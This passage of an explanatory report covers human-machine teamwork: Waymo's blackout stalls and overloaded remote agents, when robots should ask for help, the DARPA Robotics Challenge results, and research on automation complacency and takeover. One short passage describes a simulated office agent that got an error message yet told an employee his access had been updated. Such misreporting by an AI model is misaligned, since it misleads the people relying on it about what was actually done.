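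Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests began to rise well above their usual volume, and agents took longer to answer. The cars wait until an agent answers, so some stood still at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

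Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the others, at least 63 according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA), people had to retrieve the car manually. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that appears to be the number of stops, since only 829 cars were there.

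The timing resembles the queue example, with hours of normal service followed by rapid deterioration once requests arrived faster than staff could handle them. This is only a partial test, because Waymo's accounts don't include how many requests there were, how long each one took or how many agents were on duty that evening. Some of the stops had other causes, such as gridlock or another driver's behaviour.

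In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide, overseeing a fleet that Axios puts at some 3,000 robotaxis, or about 43 per agent. If each request took two minutes, as in the example, one request per car every 86 minutes would keep every agent fully busy. At three requests per car per hour, a fleet of 829 cars in one city would need 83 agents, more than Waymo had on duty worldwide.

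#### A check that became a requirement

Most of the time the cars could cross a dark junction without help. In the terms of Coactive Design, the agent's confirmation should have been opportunistic, since it could make a crossing safer but the car didn't need it. Waymo made the confirmation required by having the car wait for an answer whenever it asked. When the agents fell behind, cars that could have crossed on their own had to wait.

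Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution during early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages. That is plausible, because a second opinion is worth a delay of a few seconds when the fleet is small. The rule became a weakness once hundreds of cars could request confirmation at the same time.

The city also had trouble reaching the people who could move the cars. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that dispatchers placed 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo blocked an ambulance responding to an emergency. Staff phoned Waymo at 5:28 pm and again at 5:55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late.

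At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo attributed the slow answers on the hotline to the same surge in requests that had delayed its help to the cars. The surge had therefore weakened both the cars' backup and the hotline that other people could use to report that the backup was failing.

The trouble continued for a time after the service was suspended, as we would expect from a queue. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm. SFMTA warns that these records are incomplete and that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

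Cars can also block each other, which the queue formula leaves out. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others. An agent might tell one car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer. To clear the jam, somebody has to handle the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the system treats every request separately.

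#### Fewer requests or more help?

Waymo's remedies mainly reduce the number of requests or speed up the response to a surge. The company can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context so they send fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests about dark signals triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. At the hearing, Waymo also described a system for prioritizing problems.

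These changes would help in another power cut, but an event that prompted different requests might still overwhelm the agents. Sending fewer requests also means that agents check fewer of the cars' decisions. Waymo's accounts don't show how often an agent's answer prevented a mistake, so we can't tell how much safety the extra checks provided.

In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the robotics researcher Missy Cummings called for regulation to ensure backup remote operations during a catastrophic failure. This would add capacity instead of reducing demand. The extra staff would be expensive if they were idle on ordinary days, though they might have other work they could drop. Waymo's representatives declined to say at a hearing when the company would increase its capacity.

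SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and that companies test in exercises with the city. In an earlier incident, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the Waymo hotline five times, for 38 minutes in total, without getting an effective response. A text message from the mayor got the company to act.

A company can also withdraw its cars before they need help. Barmann (2026) reported in *Monday Morning Headlines* that Waymo paused all service in San Francisco on 23 November 2026 because of approaching storms. Its cars had caused traffic backups during flooding the week before. Pausing early avoids a surge of cars needing help, but it leaves the city without robotaxis until service resumes.

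### When should a machine ask?

The dark signals illustrate a general problem. A machine that asks too rarely makes errors that its partner could have prevented, and one that asks too often uses up the partner's time. If we can put a cost on each outcome, the machine should ask when

chance of error × chance that the partner corrects it × cost of the error > cost of asking

Suppose a misread label costs the warehouse £20 to put right later, and the worker corrects 90 per cent of the errors the robot asks her about. If answering takes 50 pence of her time, the robot should ask whenever its chance of error is above 2.8 per cent (0.5 / (0.9 × 20)). If she has a queue, each new question also delays the others. When that raises the cost of asking to £5, the robot should ask only above 28 per cent. A fixed threshold set for a quiet morning is therefore too low for a busy one. Similarly, a rule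 from Waymo's early deployment was wrong for a large fleet in a blackout.

The rule also needs the estimated chance of error to vary from case to case. Because the brittle robot was "95 per cent sure" of every label, it would ask about all 1,000 parcels on a quiet morning and about none on a busy one.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes how a robot that plans with a language model can decide when to ask for help. If the robot is told to put a bowl in the microwave and there is a metal one and a plastic one, it has more than one plausible next action. The model scores several options, and the robot keeps those above a threshold. It acts if one option remains and asks for help if several do. The researchers set the threshold with a statistical method called conformal prediction, which uses example tasks with known answers to ensure that the correct option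 is kept in a chosen share of cases.

The guarantee holds only if new tasks resemble the examples. In unfamiliar conditions, the robot may keep only a wrong option and act on it without asking. It may also find many options plausible and ask far more often than its designers planned for.

AI agents that write software face a similar choice when their instructions are incomplete. In *Interactive Agents to Overcome Ambiguity in Software Engineering*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) removed details from descriptions of programming problems and gave the agents a simulated user who knew the missing details. The agents did better when they asked the user for them. But they had difficulty telling incomplete instructions from complete ones, so they could fail to ask for information that would have helped.

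Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined real use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This suggests that asking has become an important part of how people and agents share work. It doesn't show that the agent asked at the right moments, because an agent can ask often, sometimes unnecessarily, and still not ask when it is confidently wrong.

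After acting, an agent also has to recognise when something has gone wrong. The simulated office agent had good reason to ask for help when it received an error message, but instead it told the employee that his access had been updated. A designer can guard against this failure with a fixed rule, such as sending any error message about a permissions change to a person. These rules don't depend on the agent's confidence, but they cover only the problems that somebody has thought of.

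### Passing on work while it is under way

Asking one particular partner for help fails if that partner is busy or out of action. A team is less fragile if any free and able member can take over a task, but members then need to know which tasks nobody is doing. *Interdependence design principles in practice* proposes joint activity graphs for this purpose. These graphs describe the work in a form that software can run, but they don't specify who does each part.

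Each task in the graph has subtasks, inputs, outputs, a rule for combining the results of the subtasks, and links that show which result feeds into which task. "Fetch a parcel" might have the subtasks of looking up the shelf, driving there, reading the label and gripping the box. All of them must succeed, so the combining rule is "and". If either the robot or the worker could read the label, the rule for that subtask could be "or". In reliability engineering, "and" corresponds to a series system and "or" to a parallel path.

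The shelf number is an output of the first subtask and an input to the second, so the robot can't start driving before somebody has looked it up. These links between subtasks also show who needs to hear about a change, which gives the team observability without requiring everyone to watch everything. Information is relevant to an active task if it matches one of the task's inputs, or an input to an earlier task whose result the active task uses. If the manager moves the parcel to another shelf, the software can work out that whoever is driving there needs to know and that the worker packing a different order does not.

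A program called the JAG Engine runs the graph and tracks who is taking part in each task. If a member drops out, the others can see this and take over the work.

How finely the designer divides the work determines where a partner can join in. A person can usually grasp an object without help, so "grab" can be a single step. A robot may need help to find the object or choose which direction to approach it from, and a partner can help with these only if they are separate steps. Likewise, the hose script became correctable once the operator had access to its individual movements.

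#### Capture the flag

The IHMC researchers tested the graphs in a version of capture the flag, in which each team tries to bring the other's flag back to its own base. The teams consisted of drones and ground devices that acted as mines. The mines could not move by themselves, but drones could move them. Drones could also carry the flag and send an enemy drone back to its base by outnumbering it. The researchers limited how far each machine could see to give teammates a reason to share information.

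In simulation, teams ranged from five to 23 machines, and all used the same graph. There were also five-against-five and six-against-six games with real hardware. When the enemy sent an attacking drone back to base, another drone could notice that nobody was going for the flag and take over. When two drones went for the same mine, distance and which had come first determined which of them should look for another. Drones could also plan a route around enemies that only a distant teammate had seen.

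Designers also need to plan the takeover itself, as one early failure shows. A drone was carrying a mine when the teammate going for the flag dropped out. The drone correctly switched to the more urgent task and flew to the flag, but it couldn't pick the flag up because it was still holding the mine. It kept trying because its instructions didn't include putting the mine down first. The researchers concluded that designers must specify how to interrupt a task cleanly, including which objects or resources the machine has to release.

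According to the article, the teams did at least as well as teams under full central control, and they coped better when they lost communication or members. The article mostly describes episodes from the games, which show that machines can reassign work in this way but not how often they succeed. All the players were also machines. The engine can propose an action for a person to accept, reject or counter, but in a fast game the opportunity may pass before the person understands the situation well enough to choose.

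## Did robots designed to be helped perform better?

IHMC prepared its hose script for the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a competition held in three stages between 2013 and 2015. Robots did disaster-response tasks while their operators worked out of sight over a poor connection. Boston Engineering (2022) calls the final stage easily the largest display of semi-autonomous humanoid robots working with remote operators. IHMC used Coactive Design throughout and finished first or second in every stage, but it is harder to establish how much the method contributed.

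### The three stages

In June 2013 the teams competed in simulation. Each programmed the same virtual Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, to cross rough terrain, drive a vehicle, and handle a hose and a valve. DARPA limited the data that could pass between operator and robot. IHMC won with 52 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

The Trials, in December of that year, used real robots, which had to turn valves, open doors, cut through a wall, drive, climb a ladder, attach a hose, clear debris and cross rough terrain. For each task, a team could earn three points for progress and a fourth for finishing without anyone physically intervening. Schaft, a Japanese team, won with 27 points out of 32, and IHMC came second with 20. Johnson recounts that the IHMC team had struggled to move its software from the simulation to hardware, and that the robots again had to work with degraded communications.

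The Finals, in June 2015, combined eight tasks into one continuous run of at most an hour. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *DARPA Challenge Lessons Feed New Projects* reports that 23 teams took part and only three completed every task. Each task was worth one point, and the faster team won ties. The Robot Report ranks the top three as KAIST of South Korea, IHMC, and Carnegie Mellon's Tartan Rescue.

| Stage | Format | IHMC's result |
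|---|---|---|
| Virtual stage, June 2013 | Simulated Atlas | First, with 52 points to 39 |
| Trials, December 2013 | Real robots, eight separate tasks | Second, with 20 points to 27 |
| Finals, June 2015 | Real robots, eight tasks in one hour | Second, with all eight tasks completed |

In the Finals, the only link that always worked carried 9,600 bits a second, so a 100-kilobyte photograph would take more than 80 seconds to send. A faster link was fully available only on parts of the course. Operators therefore couldn't steer a robot's every movement. The robot had to balance and carry out movements by itself, and its operators had to choose carefully what to look at and what to correct.

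### The control that IHMC rarely used

In IHMC's runs of the hose task in the virtual stage, the operator gave 99 per cent of his arm commands through a virtual arm on his screen. He gave the other 1 per cent by an alternative method, but three of the five runs would have failed without it, according to Johnson and his colleagues' 2014 article on Coactive Design.

The two figures are consistent because each run involves many commands. Suppose a run takes 90 arm commands, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of being one the usual method can't handle. The chance that the usual method can handle all 90 is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 per cent, so the operator needs the alternative in about 60 per cent of runs. Removing the alternative because people seldom use it would have made most runs fail.

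Five runs are too few to show how common the problem was, because three in five is compatible with a true share anywhere between about 15 and 95 per cent. The team also judged that the runs would have failed without the alternative, but nobody repeated them with it switched off. That judgement is fairly safe if the hand was stuck in a position that the virtual arm could not get it out of, and less safe if the operator simply chose the quicker tool.

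IHMC also had two methods for turning a valve. The robot worked autonomously in one and shared the work with the operator in the other. Johnson and his colleagues reported that the shared method took less than a week to develop and was more reliable. This is the closest the record comes to a controlled comparison, since one team built both methods for the same task. It also suggests that designing for a partner can save programming time, although the other examples in this report might suggest that it adds work.

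The way another team turned valves in the Finals shows why sharing a task can take little effort. *No Falls, No Resets*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes the entry of WPI-CMU, a joint team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and Carnegie Mellon. The operator sent the robot to the area and used the mouse to draw a line over the valve in a camera image. Software then worked out the valve's position and outline, and the robot put its fingers inside the wheel and turned it. A person can recognise a valve at a glance but can't judge its distance to the centimetre from a picture, so the robot used its sensors for that. The team counted this among its most reliable tasks.

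A third group, Phillips-Grafflin, Suay and colleagues (2015), took a similar approach in *From Autonomy to Cooperative Traded Control of Humanoid Manipulation Tasks*. Their system for the valve task passes control back and forth between the robot and a team of operators. They designed it for unreliable communication, which makes the result of any single command uncertain.

A shared method still requires an operator's attention each time. For a competition with a handful of valves, a week of programming and a few mouse strokes are worthwhile. A company whose robots turned thousands of valves a day might do better to spend months developing the autonomous method and use the shared one only when the autonomous one failed.

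### Freezing before the fall

WPI-CMU's strategy depended on detecting trouble early, stopping, and letting an operator fix the problem. Like IHMC, the team used an Atlas, and it scored 14 of 16 possible points over the two days of the Finals. Atkeson and colleagues report that it was the only team to try every task on both days without the robot falling or needing a reset, in which people physically rescue it.

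The software had to recognise that a fall was coming while the robot could still avoid it. Engineers use the capture point for this, which is roughly the spot where a moving robot would have to put its foot to come to a stop. If x is the position of the robot's centre of mass, v its horizontal speed, h its height above the ground and g the acceleration due to gravity, then

capture point = x + v × √(h/g)

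When this point gets close to the edge of the area that the feet enclose, the robot is in danger. But the formula leaves out forces from outside, such as a wall that the robot is pushing against. WPI-CMU therefore estimated the outside force F and added its effect on a robot of mass m:

corrected capture point = x + v × √(h/g) + F × h / (m × g)

For example, if a 150-kilogram robot with its centre of mass one metre up stands still while a wall pushes back with 75 newtons, its ordinary capture point stays under its centre of mass because the robot isn't moving yet. The corrected capture point has already shifted by five centimetres. If the safe area ends four centimetres away, the software stops the arm before the robot begins to tip.

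The quality of the fall warnings depended on the signal used. Warnings based on the centre of mass alone usually came too late, because that measure leaves out speed. The centre of pressure, the point where the ground's push on the feet is centred, was noisy and gave too many false alarms. Once, it indicated a new fall while the operator was bringing the robot back to safety.

That occasion was the second run, when the robot's right forearm failed as it started to cut the wall. The loose forearm wedged the drill into the wall and pushed the robot backwards. The software froze the arm but kept the balance controller running, and the operator then moved the robot out of danger. The robot lost the point for cutting but went on to the next task. At the rehearsal, the software had also kept both feet on the ground when the robot's head guard caught on a door frame.

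On the first day, the operators themselves noticed that the robot had put a foot down across two cinder blocks instead of on one. They stopped it, then planned and carried out a recovery. The robot took about four seconds over each step and could pause at any point, so they had time to think before the error became irreversible. They could not have balanced the robot themselves over such a slow link.

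This safety took time, and the first run finished with only about 30 seconds of the hour left. Both attempts at the cutting task failed, one because of a programming error and the other because of the broken forearm. Like MIT, WPI-CMU switched off fall detection while the robot climbed out of the car, because the robot's position relative to the car was too hard to estimate. For that task the team relied on the operator alone.

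IHMC used a similar signal differently, playing a beep to its operator when the capture point was off by about two centimetres during arm movements. The beeps came faster as the error grew, so he could monitor it without watching the robot. Above four centimetres the arm stopped automatically, even if he was too slow to react. IHMC told Atkeson and colleagues that this setup greatly reduced the demands on the operator's attention, because he no longer had to preview each movement and check it three times for collisions.

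### When the partner causes the failure

Members of the WPI-CMU team also asked the other teams what had gone wrong. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, combines the answers with the team's own review of the videos. All of the top six teams had made major operator errors, each leading to a fall, a failed task, a long delay or a reset. The researchers had entered the contest believing that the robots were the problem and left believing that the operators were, although they also credited operators with the robots' good performance.

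The inquiry began partly as an argument between two Carnegie Mellon teams. Falling was not supposed to be a concern for Tartan Rescue's robot, CHIMP, which ran on tracks, but it fell, and its two runs went very differently. WPI-CMU's two-legged robot stayed up and performed almost identically on both days. One explanation was that CHIMP's operators had been trying for a fast time and WPI-CMU's had not. The researchers found no evidence that any robot fell because it moved too fast to keep its balance. Time pressure caused problems because people made mistakes when they hurried.

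That conclusion favors the side that wrote the study, and the data don't rule out bias. Teams answered voluntarily, and each described its own failures. Operator errors may be overrepresented because an operator who pressed the wrong button probably knows it, while a slightly wrong friction estimate can go unnoticed. But teams also had little reason to report their own operators' mistakes.

IHMC reported that its robot walked faster and fell less often once a fall was no longer final, because the operators' attitude changed. They may have worked better when they worried less. Slowing down therefore isn't always the remedy. A mistake that people can undo does less harm and may also be less likely to happen.

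The operator could be a single point of failure in another way. According to Atkeson and colleagues, CHIMP appears to have lost its connection during several tasks on the second day, when full communications were scheduled. It was driving during one of these losses and crashed the car. The researchers argue that its software could easily have stopped the car or driven the whole course. WPI-CMU's robot also lost its connection and stood in front of the stairs for at least six minutes of its timed run. Neither team had programmed its robot to continue without an operator. Robots designed to be helped therefore also need a way to act when the connection fails.

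#### Failures that no operator caused

Small changes exposed how brittle many of the robots were. KAIST, the eventual winner, had trouble with a drill bit slightly longer than the one it had practised with. The Japanese team AIST-NEDO's robot misjudged the height of the ground by four centimetres and fell. At the Finals, WPI-CMU had to change settings that had been stable in its replica of the course. IHMC, MIT and WPI-CMU had programming errors that extensive testing had missed, and one of these errors helped cause IHMC's fall on the stairs on the first day.

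Some results also depended on hardware. The Atlas robots' forearms failed so often that WPI-CMU rarely had two working at once. The team's drill method needed both, so each forearm was a single point of failure. MIT's method also needed two hands, and the team had to skip the drill on the first day after a fall broke a forearm. IHMC used one hand and succeeded on both days.

A method that works better in the laboratory can do worse on the course, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each forearm works 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other. The two-handed method succeeds 95 per cent of the time when both forearms work, and the one-handed method succeeds 80 per cent of the time when at least one does. Overall, the two-handed method would succeed about 47 per cent of the time and the one-handed method about 73 per cent.

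| Method | Chance that enough arms work | Chance of success if they do | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hands | 49% | 95% | 47% |
| Either hand | 91% | 80% | 73% |

This is redundancy inside the robot. It gave IHMC an advantage over two strong rivals with the same hardware, and it was unrelated to how well the operator could see or correct the robot's actions.

### More automation, fewer operators

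Independent evidence from the Trials suggests that teams with less human involvement did better. For *Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials*, Yanco, Norton and colleagues (2015) observed eight of the 15 competing teams, both at the robot and in the control room. They associated better performance with more automation, fewer operators, and more sensor fusion, which means combining readings from several sensors into one picture.

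This is less of a problem for Coactive Design as its designers describe it than for a version that aims to keep people busy. A partner who could improve the result need not intervene at every step, and IHMC's operator, at his best, let half of the hose scripts run without intervening. Additional operators also have to coordinate with one another, which takes time and can cause misunderstandings, so one person who sees the whole situation may be a better partner than three who each see part of it.

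The finding rests on only eight teams, and a team with more money and experience probably has better automation, better sensors and better-trained operators, so observers can't easily separate their effects. When the evaluators extended their work to the Finals, Boston Engineering reported that success depended on high levels of technique and training, together with sensor fusion and the use of simulation before execution. Simulating a movement first makes the robot more predictable, since the operator sees what it is about to do. But training could also explain the results, because skilled operators would perform well with almost any interface.

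Atkeson and colleagues likewise note that operators could control these robots only after months of practice, and made errors even then. They want interfaces that show less, offer fewer options and let the operator undo mistakes. Their ideal might be a large green button for "go" and a much larger red one for "stop". But they also found that operators wanted to command the robot at many levels, from a single joint to a whole task, and to switch quickly between them. These aims conflicted in IHMC's hose runs, where an interface with only the most common control would have been simpler but would have failed.

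### Was it the design?

IHMC's results were not luck. It finished first or second in all three stages, and even if only 15 teams had entered each one, a team placed by lot would do that about once in 420 attempts. IHMC's chief executive pointed out in *IHMC's 'Running Man' is second best in robotics competition* that IHMC also came first in the Finals among the teams using Atlas, so a better robot doesn't explain its place there. But these results don't show which of the team's habits made it successful.

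Lockheed Martin's entry is a counterexample. *Trusted Remote Operation of Proximate Emergency Robots (TROOPER)* (2015) describes a design that sounds much like IHMC's. The operator states a goal and the software assembles a chain of subtasks. If one fails, the software builds a new chain. The operator can intervene at any stage, and does more as his confidence in the automation falls. The team used an Atlas robot and placed eighth in both the virtual stage and the Trials, then 18th in the Finals. It blamed the Finals result on controls that weren't robust enough and on time lost while driving.

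An operator who can take over at any stage can't help if the robot falls between stages. The counterexample therefore shows that support was insufficient, not that it was worthless. A robot also has to be good enough to reach the points where its operator can help.

IHMC attributes its performance to its walking algorithms and the way it developed and tested software, as well as to the Coactive Design method. *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* lists lessons about hardware and software alongside those about human-robot teamwork. It says the design method helped the team focus limited resources, but that the competition schedule left little room for extensive experiments. After the Finals, IHMC worked on reducing the help Atlas needed by making it walk more robustly and do more of each task autonomously.

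The competition also had no control group. Atkeson and colleagues were surprised by how alike the teams were. No robot was fully autonomous or fully remote-controlled. The robots planned their own steps, which people could usually adjust. In most teams, an operator pointed out the object, software located it more precisely, and the operator did nothing more unless something went wrong. In The Robot Report, Tartan Rescue's leader described his team's approach as giving the robot what the robot is good at and the human what the human is good at. That wording is close to the function allocation that IHMC's researchers had rejected, yet the outlet called the two teams' methods similar. The ranking therefore compares human-robot partnerships and gives little evidence of how a robot without a partner would have done.

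A direct test would keep the robot, the walking software and the operators the same and change only the interface. For example, it could randomly assign operators a script they could edit or one they could only start and stop. Nobody ran this experiment at the Challenge, but the comparison of the two valve methods comes closest. WPI-CMU's freezes come next, because the forces the robot recorded suggest that it would very likely have fallen without the software and the operator. Both concern particular tasks, and they support a narrower claim than the rankings seem to: at identifiable moments, a partner who could see the problem and act on it saved a run that would probably have failed.

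### Humanoid robots since the Challenge

IHMC has kept using the method on a newer humanoid, Nadia. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (Calvert and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface in which an operator builds a new behaviour by placing goals for the robot's hands and feet in a three-dimensional scene. The paper includes interdependence tables for approaching a task and opening a door, and timings from the real robot for a push door and for picking up and placing an object. A 2024 paper from the same group, *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals*, extended the work to several types of door and let the robot save time by carrying out some actions simultaneously.

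Doors are a fair subject for comparison, since WPI-CMU's robot went through one sideways at the Finals to avoid hitting the frame. But the newer robots have better hardware, sensors and vision software, so faster passage doesn't show what the operator's involvement adds. The work in the 2026 thesis on humanoid behaviours also depends on expert operators, and the effect of their training is as hard to separate from the effect of the interface as it was in 2015. These projects show that engineers can still build useful robots that rely on operators, but they also lack a control group.

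Researchers could learn more from such trials by counting links between actions, as the Overcooked study did. They would record each time an operator's correction made the robot's next action possible. This count would miss rescues such as WPI-CMU's two freezes, whose value lies in preventing falls. To include them, researchers would have to replay each moment in simulation without the freeze and see whether the robot stayed up.

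## How well do people work as the backup for automation?

The operators at the Robotics Challenge had practised for months, expected their robots to fail, and had plenty to do during a run. Most people who back up automation have the duller job of watching a machine that nearly always works and taking over when it fails.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that using people as the backup for automation can leave them with a job that nobody could do well. She wrote mainly about operators in process industries. A designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate. Those tasks are often the hardest, and automation has taken away the easy ones that gave the operator practice.

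### What the operator loses

Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects back and forth. After a long period of watching the automation, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner. If the process then starts to oscillate, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or his own corrections are the cause.

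Knowledge of how the plant behaves fades too, and people acquire it mainly by controlling the plant and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand. Later generations of supervisors would not have that experience.

Even a skilled operator needs time to find out what state the plant is in, but one who takes over from a failed automatic controller may have only seconds. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing.

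Better automation makes these problems worse. An operator who works 160 hours a month and has to take over once every 1,000 hours gets real practice about twice a year. If engineers make the controller ten times as reliable, she gets it about once every five years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely intervene.

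An operator who only has to watch and call for help may have trouble staying attentive. Bainbridge cited experiments, published by Mackworth in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people can keep their visual attention on a source for only about half an hour when little happens. An automatic alarm can do the monitoring instead, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working. Some managers make operators write down readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

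Operators also can't verify each of a computer's decisions as it happens if the company installed the computer because it decides better or faster than they do. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable, and they may have no good basis for that judgment either.

In her paper, Bainbridge argues from earlier research and reports no experiment of her own. Her claim about attention is the most testable part of the paper, and later experiments support a narrower version of it.

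### Do people stop checking?

Pilots and accident investigators use "complacency" to mean failing to watch a system because of an unjustified belief that it is working properly. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested for it with 40 people across two experiments on a simple computer flight simulation (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993). *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes one such experiment, with 24 adults, in more detail.

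Each participant used a joystick to keep a symbol centred, moved fuel between tanks, and backed up an automated system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults appeared on the gauges every ten minutes, and the automation corrected most of them. When it missed one, the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The researchers told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable.

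For half of the participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant, with either 14 or 9 faults out of 16 detected. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. Both halves therefore faced the same number of missed faults on average. Participants in the variable condition were soon catching more than 80 per cent of these missed faults. In the constant condition the detection rate stayed low, and the difference was statistically significant from the second ten-minute block onwards.

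On average, the automation missed 4.5 faults every ten minutes. A person who catches 80 per cent of these lets 0.9 through. Someone who catches 40 per cent, a figure chosen for illustration, lets 2.7 through, which is three times as many even though the automation is equally reliable.

Performance did not differ significantly between people whose constant automation missed two faults in ten minutes and those whose automation missed seven, although we might expect people to trust the worse system less and watch it more closely. The researchers suggested that people form an early opinion of a system and stop revising it if the system keeps behaving the same way. They switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes. Participants who were used to constant reliability then improved, but they still did not catch up with the others.

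In the 1993 paper, however, people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whether the automation's reliability was constant or variable. They could therefore notice the faults, but they missed them when other tasks competed for their attention. This doesn't refute Bainbridge's claim about attention, because the gauges showed more than one fault a minute and she was concerned with screens on which almost nothing happens.

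Real automation also fails far less often than it did in these experiments. The 1992 report suggests that complacency might matter even when automation is between 99 and 100 per cent reliable, but the experiment did not test that range.

### When is an aid worse than no aid?

Many automated systems only advise, and a person makes the decision. Bad advice can make someone perform worse than they would have alone. Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined the results of 20 studies of diagnostic aids, such as warning systems, and estimated that an aid is worse than no aid when its reliability is below about 70 per cent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75 per cent and notes that people may keep depending on a less reliable aid even though they would do better to ignore it.

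A simple model shows how this can happen. If a person would be right in a share h of cases alone, the aid is right in a share r, and the person follows the aid without checking in a share f of cases, then

accuracy with the aid = f × r + (1 − f) × h

Suppose the warehouse worker reads 80 per cent of damaged labels correctly and accepts an aid's reading half the time.

| Aid's reliability | Worker with the aid | Worker alone |
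|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 85% | 80% |
| 96% | 88% | 80% |

In this model, the aid does harm whenever it is less reliable than the worker, so the threshold depends on how reliable she is. The 70 per cent figure is an average across particular tasks, so a designer shouldn't apply it to an expert who is right 95 per cent of the time. The bottom row also shows that the worker gains less from a good aid than she could, because she would be right 96 per cent of the time if she accepted every reading.

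Experiments have also found that people with an automated aid fall well short of the best performance they could achieve. In a later study, *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right 60, 85 or 96 per cent of the time, and the two more reliable aids helped.

Researchers work out that best performance with d′, a measure of how well an observer distinguishes a signal from noise. An observer with a d′ of 0 is guessing. If signals occur half the time and the observer doesn't favour either answer, the chance of being right is Φ(d′/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two observers who err independently and combine their evidence perfectly reach

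combined d′ = √(d₁² + d₂²)

An aid with a d′ of 3 is right 93 per cent of the time, and a person with a d′ of 1.5 is right 77 per cent. Together they could reach a d′ of 3.35 and be right 95 per cent of the time. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* tested people with an aid that had a d′ of 3 and also indicated how certain each judgement was. They performed about as well as predicted by the least efficient models of how people might combine the two judgements. Pairs of people worked together much more efficiently.

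The paper attributes this to disuse, meaning that people gave the aid too little weight. In the gauge experiments, people relied on the automation too much, but the task was different. Watching the gauges took attention away from other work, so people watched them less. In the detection task, people had to give an answer every time, and many seem to have preferred their own answer to the aid's.

Disuse matters for a backup because a person who overrules the machine can spoil a correct result. The earlier coverage calculation did not count such mistakes. Suppose a robot gets 95 per cent of steps right and the worker corrects 72 per cent of its errors. She cancels the whole benefit if she also spoils one correct step in 26. A more reliable robot leaves her fewer errors to correct and more correct steps to spoil, so if it gets 99 per cent right, spoiling one in 138 is enough.

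### Does more automation mean a worse takeover?

Automation can do a small or large part of a task. In a hospital, one system might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, a second suggest a diagnosis, a third recommend a treatment, and a fourth carry it out with an infusion pump. Eighteen experiments have compared two or more degrees of automation in fields such as aviation and process control.

Researchers usually combine experiments by averaging the sizes of their effects, but few of these experiments reported effect sizes. A less conventional method, which works without them, is to compare rankings. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. Without ties, it is

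τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It is 1 if every increase in automation goes with a better result, and −1 if every increase goes with a worse one. The averages were as follows.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
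| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation tended to improve routine work but make people worse at taking over when it failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall further. More automation may also have reduced people's workload, though that result narrowly missed statistical significance.

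In six of the experiments, automation went from interpreting information to choosing an action. The averages for these six were more extreme, at +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown. One explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation and so are better prepared to take over. However, only two of the six seem to have measured performance after a breakdown, so the −0.90 is much weaker evidence than it looks.

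A designer also can't tell from τ how large an effect is, which she needs to know to decide whether more automation is worthwhile. Suppose the automation works in 9,900 of 10,000 cases and breaks down in the other 100. With a less automated system, the operator and machine together get 90 per cent of the ordinary cases right, and the operator alone gets 80 per cent of the breakdowns right. With a more automated one, the figures are 95 and 50 per cent.

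| | Errors in ordinary cases | Errors in breakdowns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less automated | 990 | 20 | 1,010 |
| More automated | 495 | 50 | 545 |

The more automated system is better overall, even though its operator is much worse at taking over. The less automated one is the better choice only if an error during a breakdown does more than 16.5 times as much harm as an ordinary error, which could easily be true for an aircraft but is unlikely for parcels.

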